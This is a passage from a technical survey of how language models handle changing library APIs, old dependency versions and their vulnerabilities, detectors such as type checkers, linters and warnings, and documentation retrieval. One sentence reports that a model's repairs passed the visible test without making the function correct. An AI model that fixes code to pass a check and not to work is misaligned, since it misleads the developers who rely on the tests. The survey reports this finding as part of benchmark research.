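| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.8% | 56.1% | 65.9% | 48.8% (Claude Code) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0% | 56.7% | 61.3% | 54.0% (Mini-SWE Agent) |

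Claude 4 Sonnet had the best result with documentation, at 59.4%. For most models, the search found only about half of the relevant documents, which probably limited the benefit of documentation.

Feedback from the visible test raised the score of every model that received it by 11 to 34 points, but the models improved more on the visible test than on the hidden ones. GPT-4.1 initially passed 49.1% of the visible tests and 48.5% of the hidden ones. After feedback, it passed 76.8% and 63.4%. Some of its repairs evidently fixed the visible case without making the function correct.

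Running code in a sandbox also helped agents that had web search, though not all of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, searching with DuckDuckGo, rose from 41.7% to 55.3% when it could run its code, while Gemini 1.5 Pro, searching with Perplexity, fell slightly from 46.5% to 44.4%.

GPT-4.1's score depended heavily on the benchmark. It averaged 71.7 on LibEvoBench's changing APIs but solved only 48.5% of GitChameleon's problems. Each LibEvoBench task requires one name or one set of parameters, while a GitChameleon solution must be a whole working function. Misra and colleagues also built every GitChameleon problem around a library change that could break the solution.

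### The same task under old and new versions

VersionExec compares old and new versions more directly. Le-Anh, Le Hai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Repository Boundaries*, took 316 existing programming tasks and set up two environments for each. One has older versions of 13 libraries, such as pandas 1.3.5 and seaborn 0.9.0, and the other has newer ones, such as pandas 2.0.3 and seaborn 0.13.2. The table shows the percentage of solutions that passed, with and without the library names and versions in the prompt:

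| Model | Old versions, not stated | Old versions, stated | New versions, not stated | New versions, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 24.7% | 26.5% | 34.8% | 35.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.7% | 28.6% | 36.8% | 36.1% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 31.5% | 35.3% | 41.4% | 44.3% |

Without version information, all three models did about 10 points worse under the old versions. Stating the versions recovered 2 to 4 of those points. In one task, GPT-OSS-120B called seaborn's `histplot`, which doesn't exist in the old version, even though it had retrieved the official documentation. The older function `distplot` would have worked.

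This result can be reconciled with LibEvoBench, where the newest releases were the hardest, if models do best with the versions that appear most often in their training data and worse with anything older or newer. VersionExec's "new" versions are mostly several years old, and plenty of code for them was available for training.

Scores on VersionExec and GitChameleon aren't directly comparable, because Le-Anh and colleagues removed every VersionExec task for which GPT-5.4 produced a solution that passed in both environments, which left an unusually hard set. The filter also kept tasks that GPT-5.4 failed for reasons unrelated to versions. Among 737 failures without version information, only 156 were attribute or type errors, the usual signs of a missing function or a wrong argument. Another 413 were failed assertions, which can come from a changed library or from an ordinary mistake.

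### What each kind of test misses

The first large benchmarks graded generated code by comparing text. *VersiCode* (2024) tested models on version-specific code and found significant limitations in GPT-4o and LLaMA 3. According to Misra and colleagues, it relied mainly on string matching, which checks whether the output contains the expected text. This method is easy enough to apply to a very large dataset, but it can reject correct code written another way, and it doesn't test whether the code works.

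LibEvolutionEval (Kuhar and colleagues, 2024) tested code completion across eight libraries. Cipollone and colleagues criticise it because most of its items involve APIs that never changed, and because its score counts version errors and invented names together.

Checking a model's answers against a compatibility matrix can show whether an API belongs to another version or never existed, but not whether the program works. GitChameleon measured how often solutions called all the APIs in the reference solution and how often they passed the hidden tests. GPT-4.5 called the right APIs in 52.8% of problems but passed the tests in only 40.8%, so at least 12% of its solutions used the right APIs and still failed.

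A lookup can also reject code that works. After feedback from the visible tests, GPT-4.1-mini solved 68.0% of the problems but called all the reference APIs in 46.3%, so at least a fifth of its solutions passed without calling all of them.

Running code shows whether it works on the inputs tested, but it doesn't normally catch deprecated calls, because they still work. *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models rely on such calls, using 82 tasks that could be solved with either a current or a deprecated API. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model solved 25 tasks (30.5%) when deprecated calls were allowed and 18 (22.0%) when they weren't, so 7 of its 25 working solutions depended on a deprecated API. When the model had to adapt existing code to another version, 18 of its 53 working solutions did.

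Test authors can close this gap by checking for the old call explicitly. One GitChameleon problem asks for a violin plot in seaborn 0.13.0, and its test rejects any solution that uses the deprecated parameter `bw`, including GPT-4o-mini's.

Tests also miss changes that affect only unusual inputs. *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied repairs to programs after 60 documented changes in Python, Node.js and the database SQLite. One change made Python's `sum()` more accurate, so new totals no longer matched stored ones. For each task, the researchers listed possible repairs made from documented code fragments and ran them all. Checks on typical inputs let through 41% of the wrong repairs. Adding one input based on the release note cut this to 6.5%.

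Those percentages cover a fixed set of repairs, many of which a model might never choose. In a follow-up, models wrote whole programs. The share of wrong programs that passed, among those that ran without errors on typical inputs, fell with the extra input from 51.7% to 11.4% for gpt-oss-20b and from 65.3% to 11.3% for qwen3.6. GPT-5.6-luna, a low-cost commercial model, produced few wrong programs, but 48.1% of them still passed with the extra input, down from 71.3%.

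## Which libraries and versions do models choose, and what are the security risks?

When a language model names a library version from memory, the version is often much older than the model's knowledge cutoff, and many of these old versions have publicly known security flaws. Coding agents avoid part of this problem when they install packages with a tool that fetches the latest release.

Using an old version of a library is a different fault from making an outdated call. A project can pin an old version and call it correctly, so that every test passes even though the program contains a flaw that the library's maintainers have since fixed.

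### Familiar and obsolete libraries

Models rely heavily on well-known libraries. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) asked eight models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to start a database project 100 times each. Every model used SQLAlchemy in at least 99% of its answers. A popular library is often a sensible choice, but not when most developers have good reason to stop using it.

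Lin, Liu and Bao (2026), in *Can LLMs Keep Up with Library Changes?*, collected 667 Stack Overflow questions whose accepted answers used one of 20 Python libraries that the researchers classed as obsolete. They asked five models for code that was "secure, popular, and up-to-date". Among answers that used either the old library or a listed replacement, they measured the share that used the replacement:

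| Model | All questions | Old library not named in question | Old library named in question | With a warning | With a named alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | 68.8% | 82.4% | 48.1% | 90.1% | 97.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.9% | 84.6% | 53.5% | 97.3% | 98.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75.0% | 86.7% | 56.1% | 95.9% | 98.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75.9% | 85.0% | 60.9% | 91.0% | 98.9% |
| GPT-4o | 77.8% | 85.3% | 65.9% | 97.9% | 97.5% |

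The models were best at replacing libraries that had gone unmaintained for years. GPT-4o replaced these in 96% of cases, compared with 59% for libraries that still had maintainers. It always replaced `optparse`, an old module for reading command-line options. But it replaced `pickle`, which saves Python objects to files, in only 37% of cases, the networking library Twisted in 20%, and the time-zone library `pytz` in 3%.

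Some of these failures are debatable. Twisted still has maintainers, and moving to its usual replacement, `asyncio`, means restructuring the program. `pickle` can run hostile code when it loads an untrusted file, but safer formats such as JSON can't store every Python object. Someone who asks how to do something in Twisted may want an answer that uses it, which could explain part of the drop when the question included the old library's name.

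A warning that the library was obsolete raised GPT-4o's score on `pytz` from 3% to 100%. After the warning, Qwen-Plus replaced Twisted in only 20% of cases, but this rose to 96% when the prompt also named an alternative. Both remedies work only if the user already knows that the library is out of date.

### Which versions models name

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, tested which library versions models choose, using PinTrace, a set of 1,000 Stack Overflow questions covering 267 Python libraries. Ten models answered every question under two prompts. One prompt required a version in a comment beside each import, such as `import requests  # version==2.31.0`. The other required a separate `requirements.txt` file.

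| Model | Version named, comments | Version named, `requirements.txt` | Tasks with a known vulnerability, comments | Tasks that passed the compatibility check, comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 6.5% | 46.2% | 63.2% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 94.2% | 40.5% | 50.4% | 46.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.3% | 8.5% | 50.7% | 50.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 91.2% | 19.3% | 52.1% | 19.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.4% | 15.5% | 50.5% | 46.0% |
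| Kimi-K2.5 | 71.9% | 45.9% | 55.7% | 41.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.3% | 51.3% | 54.0% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3 235B | 62.3% | 43.5% | 51.7% | 34.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 57.9% | 7.7% | 51.7% | 25.4% |
| Qwen3 30B | 26.8% | 59.2% | 36.7% | 44.6% |

How often models named a library version depended more on the format than on the model. GPT-5.4 named a version for 95% of library references in comments, but for only 6% in `requirements.txt`. When a line there has no version, pip normally installs the newest compatible release. That avoids old vulnerabilities, but it can break code that contains outdated calls.

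The typical version in the comments was 9 to 31 months older than the model's knowledge cutoff. Qwen3.5 397B had the latest cutoff, January 2026, but its median version dated from June 2023. As with deprecated calls, Wang, Wu and colleagues suggest the cause is that older releases have had more time to accumulate mentions in documentation and dependency files.

The models also converged on the same releases. The library `requests` has more than 50 published versions, but 75% of the comments for it named 2.31.0. For NumPy, 43% named 1.24.3. About 11% of library references in this format had versions that the researchers could not match to a published release. Several models wrote `opencv-python==4.8.0`, for example, although the real releases have a fourth number, as in 4.8.0.74. (Inventing a whole package is a different failure, which an attacker can exploit by registering the name.)

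### Matching versions to known vulnerabilities

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue gives identifiers to publicly known vulnerabilities. For example, CVE-2017-18342 is a flaw in versions of PyYAML before 5.1. PyYAML reads YAML, a format that many programs use for their settings.

PinTrace downloaded the Python records of the Open Source Vulnerabilities database, which gives the affected versions of each library as a list or a range. It expanded each range into individual releases, merged duplicate records, and looked up every library and version that a model had named. For example, `PyYAML==3.13` matches the record for CVE-2017-18342, while `PyYAML==5.1` does not, though it may match others. PinTrace did not check how the program uses the library.

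By this measure, 37% to 56% of tasks had at least one vulnerable version when the models wrote versions in comments. Between 63% and 75% of the vulnerable versions were rated critical or high severity. Depending on the model, 72% to 91% of the vulnerabilities were public before its knowledge cutoff.

These rates are too high for ordinary code, because PinTrace includes only libraries with at least one recorded vulnerability. The rates also include versions that no model chose. When a model named no version, the researchers substituted the latest release as of February 2026, and some of those releases had known vulnerabilities. In `requirements.txt` files, GPT-5.4 named about 176 versions, but the researchers counted 427 vulnerable ones, so at least 251 came from the substitution. Django 6.0.1, the most common vulnerable version under the comment prompt, probably came from it too, since it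 was released in January 2026, after almost all the models' cutoffs.

The most reliable figures are therefore the rates of 46% to 52% for the four models that named versions in over 90% of comments. The models also converge on risky releases regardless of the substitution. At least nine of the ten included `requests` 2.31.0, from 2023, in their output.

Telling the models to avoid versions with known vulnerabilities barely helped. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 46.2% to 44.0%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 50.5% to 54.8%. Giving them a list of the safest available versions cut the rates to 10.9% and 15.0%.

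### Old versions that no longer install

The compatibility check installed each answer's libraries under Python 3.12 and ran a type checker, which looks for errors such as missing functions without running the code. Most failures happened during installation. Some of the pinned versions conflicted with one another, and others needed `distutils`, a module that Python 3.12 removed.

The results therefore depend heavily on the Python version. On a second set of tasks, from the benchmark BigCodeBench, 91% of DeepSeek-V3.2's answers passed the check under Python 3.10, but 34% passed under 3.12. When the researchers ran the tests for 724 of these tasks under 3.12, GPT-5.4 passed 49% and the other nine models passed 6% to 18%. The scores were low mostly because the code never started. With the list of safe versions, Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass rate rose from 7% to 46%.

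### Coding agents with package managers

PinTrace tested what models remember, but an agent can look up the latest version. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, gave 60 tasks to two agents: Claude Opus 5.5 working in Claude Code, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash working in OpenCode. The tasks described a feature without mentioning any library, and each agent attempted every task three times. The researchers called a version "stale" if the agent's declaration excluded the latest release. The table counts only runs in which the agent declared the expected library:

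| Package system | Stale runs, Claude Opus 5.5 | Stale runs, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Maven (Java) | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Cargo (Rust) | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 |
| Go | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 |
| npm (JavaScript) | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
| PyPI (Python) | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 |
| All | 42 of 146 (29%) | 54 of 139 (39%) |

In Python and JavaScript, the agents mostly used commands such as `uv add` and `npm install`, which select the latest release automatically. GitHub Actions, a system for automating builds and tests, has no such command, and both agents wrote its version numbers from memory. For example, they wrote `actions/checkout@v4` when the latest release was 7.0.1. Without GitHub Actions, the overall rates would be 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek.

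An outdated version may have no vulnerabilities and may even be the right choice. Both agents chose an old version of Kotlin in most runs of a task that had to support Java 7, because newer versions had dropped Java 7 support.

Sharma and colleagues also built a tool, YUL, that checks each declaration against the package registry and blocks stale ones. With YUL, Opus ended on the latest release in 39 of 42 stale runs, and DeepSeek did so in 52 of 54. DeepSeek sometimes treated the correction as suspect. In one run, it generated reasoning that "v7 doesn't exist" and that the message might be an attack.

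### When the call itself is the flaw

The PyYAML vulnerability shows that an outdated call can itself be a security problem. Before version 5.1, `yaml.load(file)` built any Python object that the file described, so a hostile file could run commands on the computer. Version 5.1 restricted the call's default behavior and added a warning. Since version 6.0, the call fails unless the programmer specifies a loader. `yaml.safe_load(file)` accepts only plain data, such as text, numbers and lists, and works in all these versions.

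*APILOT* (Bai, Xuan and colleagues, 2024) tested ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot on several hundred tasks based on library documentation, with ten solutions per task from each tool. On the task relevant to `yaml.load`, Copilot used the function in all ten solutions and ChatGPT used it in none. The count is based only on the function's name, so it would include calls that are safe because they use the right loader.

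Bai and colleagues distinguish three kinds of outdated API:

- **Deprecated APIs** appeared in 23% of ChatGPT's solutions and 16% of Copilot's.
- **Usage-modified APIs** have new parameters or return values, or no longer exist. The rates were 52% and 32%.
- **Patched APIs** had a vulnerability that a later version fixed, with no change to the call. The rates were 83% and 57%.

The high rates for patched APIs don't necessarily mean that the generated code is faulty. For example, calling `numpy.pad`, which is on the list, is a mistake only if the project has an affected version of NumPy. Some APIs are also deprecated for reasons other than security. The pandas maintainers dropped `DataFrame.append` because it was slow and misleading.

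The APILOT tool keeps a database of outdated APIs, searches the generated code for them, and prompts the model again with a list of those to avoid. Across seven models, it cut the use of deprecated APIs from 28.8% to 5.7%.

### How much harm do old versions do?

A vulnerable version is dangerous only if an attacker can reach the flaw. A project with PyYAML 3.13 that calls only `yaml.safe_load` isn't exposed to CVE-2017-18342. *When Static Reachability Says No* (Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski, 2026) cites research by Zhou and colleagues in which 92% of the alerts from scanning dependency lists were false positives. Checking whether the program used the vulnerable functions removed 62% of those.

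Dismissing an alert because an analysis finds no path to the flaw is also risky. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski tested one such analysis on the terminal recorder asciinema. It marked 123 functions as unreachable, but 113 of them ran when the researchers used the program. They picked asciinema because two earlier analyses disagreed about it, so the error rate may be lower for other programs.

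Human projects often use old versions too. *What Is Under the Hood?* (2026) reports known-vulnerable dependencies in 395 of 494 repositories (80%) of construction-industry software. These figures aren't directly comparable with PinTrace's, because a human project's dependencies may have been current when someone chose them, while a model can add a version that is already years old to a new project.

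*Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest comparison between agents and people, based on pull requests to 2,807 popular GitHub repositories. When agents added or updated a dependency, they chose a version with an already published vulnerability in 2.46% of cases (924 of 37,574), compared with 1.64% for people (659 of 40,110). A patched version was already available for 87% of the agents' vulnerable choices. Fixing the vulnerability required moving to a new major version, which is more likely to break existing code, for 37% of the agents' vulnerable choices and 13% of the human ones.

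The agents' rate is far below PinTrace's 46% to 52%, partly because it is calculated per dependency rather than per task and includes libraries with no known vulnerabilities. Agents can also look up versions before choosing one.

People's changes fixed 1,975 vulnerabilities and introduced 659, while the agents' changes fixed 826 and introduced 924. But Singla and colleagues did not compare people and agents on matched tasks, so people may have done more of the routine security updates.

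## How are outdated calls found in generated code?

Developers can look for outdated calls by analysing the source code or by running it and watching for warnings and errors. Analysis covers lines that no test reaches, but it finds an outdated call only if someone has recorded it as outdated. Running the code reliably exposes calls to removed functions, but only on the lines that run. A call that still works and has no deprecation notice can pass both checks.

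### Working out which API a line calls

A text search for `append` finds every Python list that uses the method as well as every pandas table. A detector therefore has to work out the full name of each call first. Take these three lines:

```python
import pandas as pd
table = pd.DataFrame({"reading": [1, 2]})
table = table.append({"reading": 3}, ignore_index=True)
```

1. The first line makes `pd` an alias for `pandas`.
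2. In the second line, `pd.DataFrame` therefore means `pandas.DataFrame`, and the assignment makes `table` an object of that class.
3. In the third line, `table.append` therefore means `pandas.DataFrame.append`.
4. The detector looks up this name in a list of outdated APIs and finds that the maintainers deprecated it in version 1.4.0 and removed it in 2.0.0.

Wang and colleagues used this method to identify the calls in their study. They call the first step alias resolution and the second object type resolution. Alias resolution also covers short names, so after `from torch.linalg import lstsq`, it resolves a bare `lstsq(A, B)` to `torch.linalg.lstsq`. Their type resolution follows assignments, so it can't determine the type of `table` if `table` is a function argument.

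Someone also has to compile the list. For the study's 247 API pairs, two researchers searched independently and a third settled their disagreements. This took about three working days, and the list starts to go out of date when any library it covers has a new release. The lookup must also use the right library version, so Cipollone and colleagues resolved every call in their benchmark against the release the project had pinned.

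### Deprecation markers

Maintainers can also put the notice in the library itself, where compilers and editors can detect it. In Java, they add the `@Deprecated` annotation to a class or method. When code uses that class or method, the standard compiler prints only a short note by default, but gives a full warning if the annotation includes `forRemoval=true`. In Rust, maintainers add `#[deprecated(note = "use new_name instead")]`, and the compiler prints the note wherever code uses the old item. In TypeScript, they add a `@deprecated` comment tag. Editors usually strike through the name, but according to typescript-eslint's *no-deprecated*, TypeScript reports no type error, so a project needs a separate rule to reject such calls.

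Python gained a marker in version 3.13. Zijlstra (2022), in *PEP 702*, proposed a decorator, a line that a maintainer writes above a function or class:

```python
@deprecated("Use trunc instead")
def fix(x): ...
```

Type checkers should then report every use of `fix`, including those that a search for `fix(` would miss, such as passing the function to `map`. A maintainer can also mark just one of a function's accepted signatures, so that type checkers report calls that pass a number, for example, but not calls that pass text.

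The marker can't express every deprecation. Zijlstra counted 150 deprecations in Python's standard library, and the marker covers 83 of them. Those 83 are 74 functions, methods and classes, and 9 parameters. Another 28 were whole modules and one was a constant. The remaining 38 were hard to detect from types, such as a function that is deprecated only when no event loop is active. In the forum thread *PEP 702*, a maintainer wrote that the web framework Flask would probably not use the decorator, because it also needs to deprecate arguments and attributes.

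The type checker mypy reports deprecated features only if the option `--enable-error-code deprecated` is set, according to its *Error codes for optional checks*. Removed functions are easier to catch because mypy checks for nonexistent attributes by default (*Error codes enabled by default*). Both checks need type information for the installed version of the library, and by default mypy skips the body of any function that has no type annotations.

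### Linters that rewrite old calls

A linter checks code against a set of rules, and some linters can also fix the problems they find. Ruff, a Python linter from the company Astral, has a rule for names that NumPy 2.0 removed. Astral's *numpy2-deprecation (NPY201)* shows Ruff replacing `np.Infinity` with `np.inf` and `np.round_` with `np.round`. Ruff makes the change automatically only if the replacement also works in earlier versions of NumPy. The NumPy 2.0 migration guide recommends the rule to anyone upgrading.

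Each rule depends on a fixed list of names, but a name's meaning can change between versions. Astral's *numpy-deprecated-type-alias (NPY001)* covers aliases such as `np.int`, which the NumPy maintainers deprecated in version 1.20 and removed in 1.24. The rule leaves out `np.bool` because the maintainers brought that name back in 2.0 with a different meaning. So whether `np.bool` is outdated depends on the installed NumPy version.

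### How accurate are static checks?

Type checkers catch many calls to functions that don't exist, but they also miss many and raise false alarms. In *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026) ran the type checkers mypy and Pyright on code from six models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Qwen3 8B, which are now old.

Pyright did better overall. On GPT-4's answers to the DS-1000 benchmark, it flagged 62% of the faulty programs, and 50% of the programs it flagged were faulty. On BigCodeBench, it flagged only 20% of the faulty programs, and about a third of the programs it flagged were faulty.

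The researchers then examined 600 programs that had failed because of a missing module, a missing function or a wrong argument. They checked whether either tool had flagged the program, whether it had done so for the right reason, and whether static analysis could in principle have found the fault:

| Benchmark | Flagged | Flagged for the right reason | Detectable in principle |
|---|---|---|---|
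| DS-1000 | 56.7% | 37.6% | 77.0% |
| ODEX | 19.0% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| BigCodeBench | 23.0% | 10.0% | 48.5% |

The tools missed some faults because the library's annotations were incomplete. For example, `np.random.choice` needs a one-dimensional list of options, but its annotations don't specify this, so neither tool flagged a list of pairs. No code checker could have caught the faults caused by unclear task descriptions, which accounted for over a third of the sampled failures on ODEX and BigCodeBench.

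Asking another language model to judge the code was unreliable. OpenAI's o3-mini found 43% of GPT-4's faulty programs on DS-1000 and 11% on BigCodeBench. *Hallucination Inspector* (2026) compared a GPT-5-mini judge with a program that looks up each API in a reference list, using Android code that Qwen2.5 and Codestral had migrated to newer APIs. The judge often approved broken code and rejected valid code, while everything the lookup flagged was a real error. Both judges were small models from 2025, so current models may do better.

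Neither study measured how many deprecated calls the tools find. A type checker's success at finding them depends mainly on whether the maintainers added deprecation markers and the project turned on the check.

### Warnings at run time

Whether anyone sees a Python library's deprecation warning depends on the type of warning and on where the call is. According to Python's *warnings* documentation, `DeprecationWarning` is for other developers and `FutureWarning` is for people who use the finished program. The default settings treat them differently:

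| Where the call runs | `DeprecationWarning` | `FutureWarning` |
|---|---|---|
| In the file that the user starts | shown | shown |
| In a module that another file imports | hidden | shown |
| In a test run by `unittest` | shown | shown |
| Anywhere, with `-W error` | stops the program | stops the program |

*PEP 565* (Coghlan, 2017) explains that Python 2.7 and 3.2 hid deprecation warnings so that people using programs written in Python wouldn't see them. Since version 3.7, Python has shown them again for code in the file the user runs. A coding agent therefore sees the warning if it tries out a call in a short script, but not if it puts the same call in one of the project's modules and runs the program normally.

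A project can turn these warnings into test failures:

```
python -W error::DeprecationWarning -m unittest
```

Turning deprecation warnings into errors also stops the program on deprecated calls inside other people's libraries, which the project may be unable to fix. The filter `error:::mymodule` limits the errors to one module. A warning can appear only if a test reaches the line, and developers may leave the code unchanged despite long-standing warnings. Zijlstra notes that Python's maintainers had to restore several long-deprecated `unittest` features in version 3.11 to give users more time.

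### Testing several versions and scanning dependencies

Version-matrix testing runs the same tests under several library versions. A test that fails only under the newest release suggests that the code uses a removed call, while one that fails only under the pinned release suggests a call added after that release.

The comparison can also reveal changes that involve no outdated name. In NumPy 1.26, `np.float32(3) + 3.0` gives a 64-bit number, but from version 2.0 it gives a less precise 32-bit one. Checking the code against a list of deprecated APIs would miss this change, but a test that compares results closely enough can catch it.

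Testing only the pinned and newest releases can miss warnings that appear only in the releases between them. NumPy's maintainers deprecated `np.row_stack` in version 2.0 and removed it in 2.5. If a project is tested only under 1.26 and 2.5, the function works without a warning in the first and fails in the second. A run under 2.4 would have shown the warning.

Dependency scanners such as pip-audit and OSV-Scanner compare a project's library versions with a database of known vulnerabilities, much as PinTrace did, but they don't check whether the project's calls are up to date. Following their advice can make a call outdated. For example, upgrading PyYAML from 3.13 to 6.0 removes the flaw described in the previous section but breaks `yaml.load(file)`, so the tests need to run again after the upgrade.

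### Five outdated lines

The function below contains five kinds of outdated code. Suppose a team has pinned its project to NumPy 1.26 and wants to move to 2.5.0, which was released on 21 June (NumPy, 2026).

```python
import numpy as np

def fit(A: np.ndarray, b: np.ndarray, join: str = "row_stack"):
    noise = np.random.normal(size=len(b))          # 1
    x = np.linalg.lstsq(A, b + noise)[0]           # 2
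    whole = np.fix(x)                              # 3
    total = np.product(whole)                      # 4
    return getattr(np, join)([x, whole]), total    # 5
```

All five lines run under 1.26. The table shows what each detector finds, with NumPy 2.5 installed for the type checker:

| Line | Type checker | Ruff's NumPy rules | Run under 1.26 | Run under 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Old idiom, never deprecated | nothing | flagged | nothing | nothing |
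| 2. Changed default | nothing | nothing | warning | different result on some inputs |
| 3. Deprecated function | flagged, if the check is on | nothing | nothing | warning |
| 4. Removed function | flagged | flagged and rewritten | warning | error |
| 5. Removed function, dynamic call | nothing | nothing | nothing | error |

A dependency scanner finds none of them.

**Line 1** uses NumPy's older random-number functions. They give no deprecation warning, but Astral's *numpy-legacy-random (NPY002)* flags them because NumPy recommends a newer generator that is faster and has better statistical properties. The old functions are still useful when a program must reproduce earlier results exactly. For example, in NumPy 2.5 the maintainers corrected an error in the new generator's binomial sampler, so the same seed may now give different samples, but they left the old sampler unchanged.

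**Line 2** calls a least-squares function without setting `rcond`, which controls when the function treats a very small singular value of the matrix as zero. (Singular values near zero mean that some columns almost duplicate others.) According to NumPy's reference page, the default cut-off used to be the machine precision, about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ of the largest singular value. Since version 2.0, the function has multiplied this by the larger dimension of the matrix:

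- With 3 rows and 2 columns, the cut-off rises to about 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁶.
- With 1,000 rows and 2 columns, it rises to about 2.2 × 10⁻¹³.

If the smaller singular value in the second case is 10⁻¹⁴ times the larger, version 1.26 uses it and version 2.5 discards it, which can greatly change the answer. A test with three rows would almost never show the difference.

**Line 3** still works in NumPy 2.5, but the release notes recommend `np.trunc` instead. A function can be marked as deprecated for type checkers before it triggers a warning. According to the NumPy 2.4 notes, type checkers might already report `np.fix`, although its deprecation was still pending.

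**Line 4** fails under 2.5 because the maintainers removed `np.product` in version 2.0. Ruff can replace it with `np.prod`, which works in both versions.

**Line 5** looks up the function from text that the program supplies while running, so the static tools can't detect that it will call `np.row_stack`. Under 2.5 the program stops at line 4, so the error on line 5 appears only after someone repairs line 4 and runs the tests again.

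If a coding agent moves this function to NumPy 2.5 and runs it from another file with Python's default settings, it sees the two errors in turn. It changes the calls to `np.prod` and `np.vstack`, and the program then runs. The other three lines show no error or warning, so the agent has no reason to look anything up.

Stricter settings would show the agent more of the problems. Treating deprecation warnings as errors makes line 3 fail, and Ruff's random-number rule flags line 1. Line 2 would still pass, because NumPy stopped warning about the default after changing it. To discover that problem, the agent would have to run the code under NumPy 1.26, compare results on a suitable matrix, or read the documentation without an error to prompt it.

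## Does giving a model current documentation solve the problem?

Current documentation prevents most outdated calls if the model reads it, but it doesn't guarantee working code. When older models had the right documentation in the prompt, about a third of the programs that used the updated API still crashed. Newer agents do much better, although some don't open the documentation unless told to.

### How documentation reaches a model

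A model can use documentation only if the text gets into its prompt. Developers have five main ways to put it there:

| Method | In the prompt from the start | What the model must do |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | passages that a search program chose | read them |
| Documentation server | names and descriptions of search tools | call a tool |
| Skill | a name and a short description | open the full instructions |
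| Instruction file | the whole file | read it |
| Documentation in the package | nothing | find and open the right file |

In retrieval, a search program splits the documentation into passages, scores each one for relevance to the task, and pastes the best matches into the model's prompt.

With a documentation server, the model does the searching. A common standard for such servers is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024. According to *MCP-in-SoS* (2026), the agent's software requests a list of tools from each server and adds their descriptions to the prompt. When the model calls a tool, the server sends back a result, which also goes into the prompt. For example, the Context7 server has one tool for identifying a library and another for fetching its documentation. Upstash, its maker, says the model decides when to call them.

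A skill is a packaged set of instructions for one kind of task, and the agent must judge from the name and description whether to open it. *Skill Roulette* (Lee, Lulla and colleagues, 2026) shows how the chance of opening every needed skill falls as a job requires more of them. If a job needs four skills and the agent opens each with a probability of 0.6, independently of the others, it opens all four only 0.6⁴ ≈ 13% of the time.

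An instruction file, usually called `AGENTS.md` (or `CLAUDE.md` for Claude Code), sits in the project's main folder. The agent's software loads it automatically in every session, so the model doesn't need to open it. Because the file takes up space in every prompt, it is better suited to short rules and pointers than to a full manual.

Maintainers can also ship documentation inside the library's package, so that each installed version comes with its own. The agent still needs a prompt to look there, which can go in an instruction file.

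### Documentation in the prompts of older models

*When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 270 API updates from versions of eight Python libraries released after December 2023. It tested eleven models with earlier training cutoffs: three sizes of DeepSeek-Coder, three of CodeLlama, four of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, and GPT-4o mini. These models are all now several generations old.

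For each update, the model had to write a short program that used the updated API. One prompt contained only a description of the change, for example that `scipy.histogram` had been removed and `numpy.histogram` should replace it. The other also included the API's documentation, with its parameters and any examples.

The researchers used GPT-5 mini to classify whether each program made at least some use of the update, which they call adoption. Its labels matched human labels in 91.4% of a sample. The researchers then ran the programs that had adopted the update, using the library version that introduced it. The "ran" columns in the table cover only those programs. The rates for each type of change are averages of the published results for the eleven models.

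| Type of update | Adopted, description only | Adopted, with documentation | Ran, description only | Ran, with documentation | Ran, with documentation and self-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deprecated or removed (45) | 59% | 95% | 46% | 77% | 79% |
| Modified (128) | 77% | 87% | 44% | 58% | 68% |
| New (97) | 88% | 97% | 38% | 64% | 75% |
| Average | 74.64% | 92.87% | 42.55% | 66.36% | 73.9% |

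The averages of 42.55% and 66.36% leave out programs that ignored the update. Across all 2,970 programs, about 34% adopted the update and ran without an error when models had only the description, and 58% did when models had the documentation. Some of these programs may still have given wrong answers, because the researchers checked only whether the programs ran without an error.

Documentation occasionally lowered the share of programs that ran. Among programs that adopted a modified API, that share fell from 78% to 70% for GPT-4o mini and from 42% to 14% for CodeLlama 13B.

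Ashik and colleagues also tried two additions to the prompt. Asking the models to reason before writing code made little difference. Asking them to self-reflect helped more. This instruction told the model to check its draft for the old function, missing parameters and invented arguments, and to rewrite the code if any check failed. With both additions, the average share of generated code that ran rose from 66.4% to 73.9%, a gain of 7.5 percentage points. The researchers report this as an 11.33% improvement, measured relative to the starting rate.

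Even with both additions, 976 of the 2,970 programs failed. GPT-5 mini sorted them by cause:

- **No adoption (195 programs):** In 42% of these, the model left out the required API or parameter. Another 16% used only the old API, and 12% mixed old and new. Many of the rest used invented functions.
- **Adoption followed by a crash (781 programs):** Wrong parameters caused 27% of the crashes, and false assumptions about the API's behaviour caused 16%. Another 48% had nothing to do with the update, such as syntax errors.

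By this count, only about 56 of the 976 failed programs (6%) contained the replaced API. Most of the others therefore failed because of mistakes in using the new API or in the rest of the program.

### When the prompt contradicts the weights

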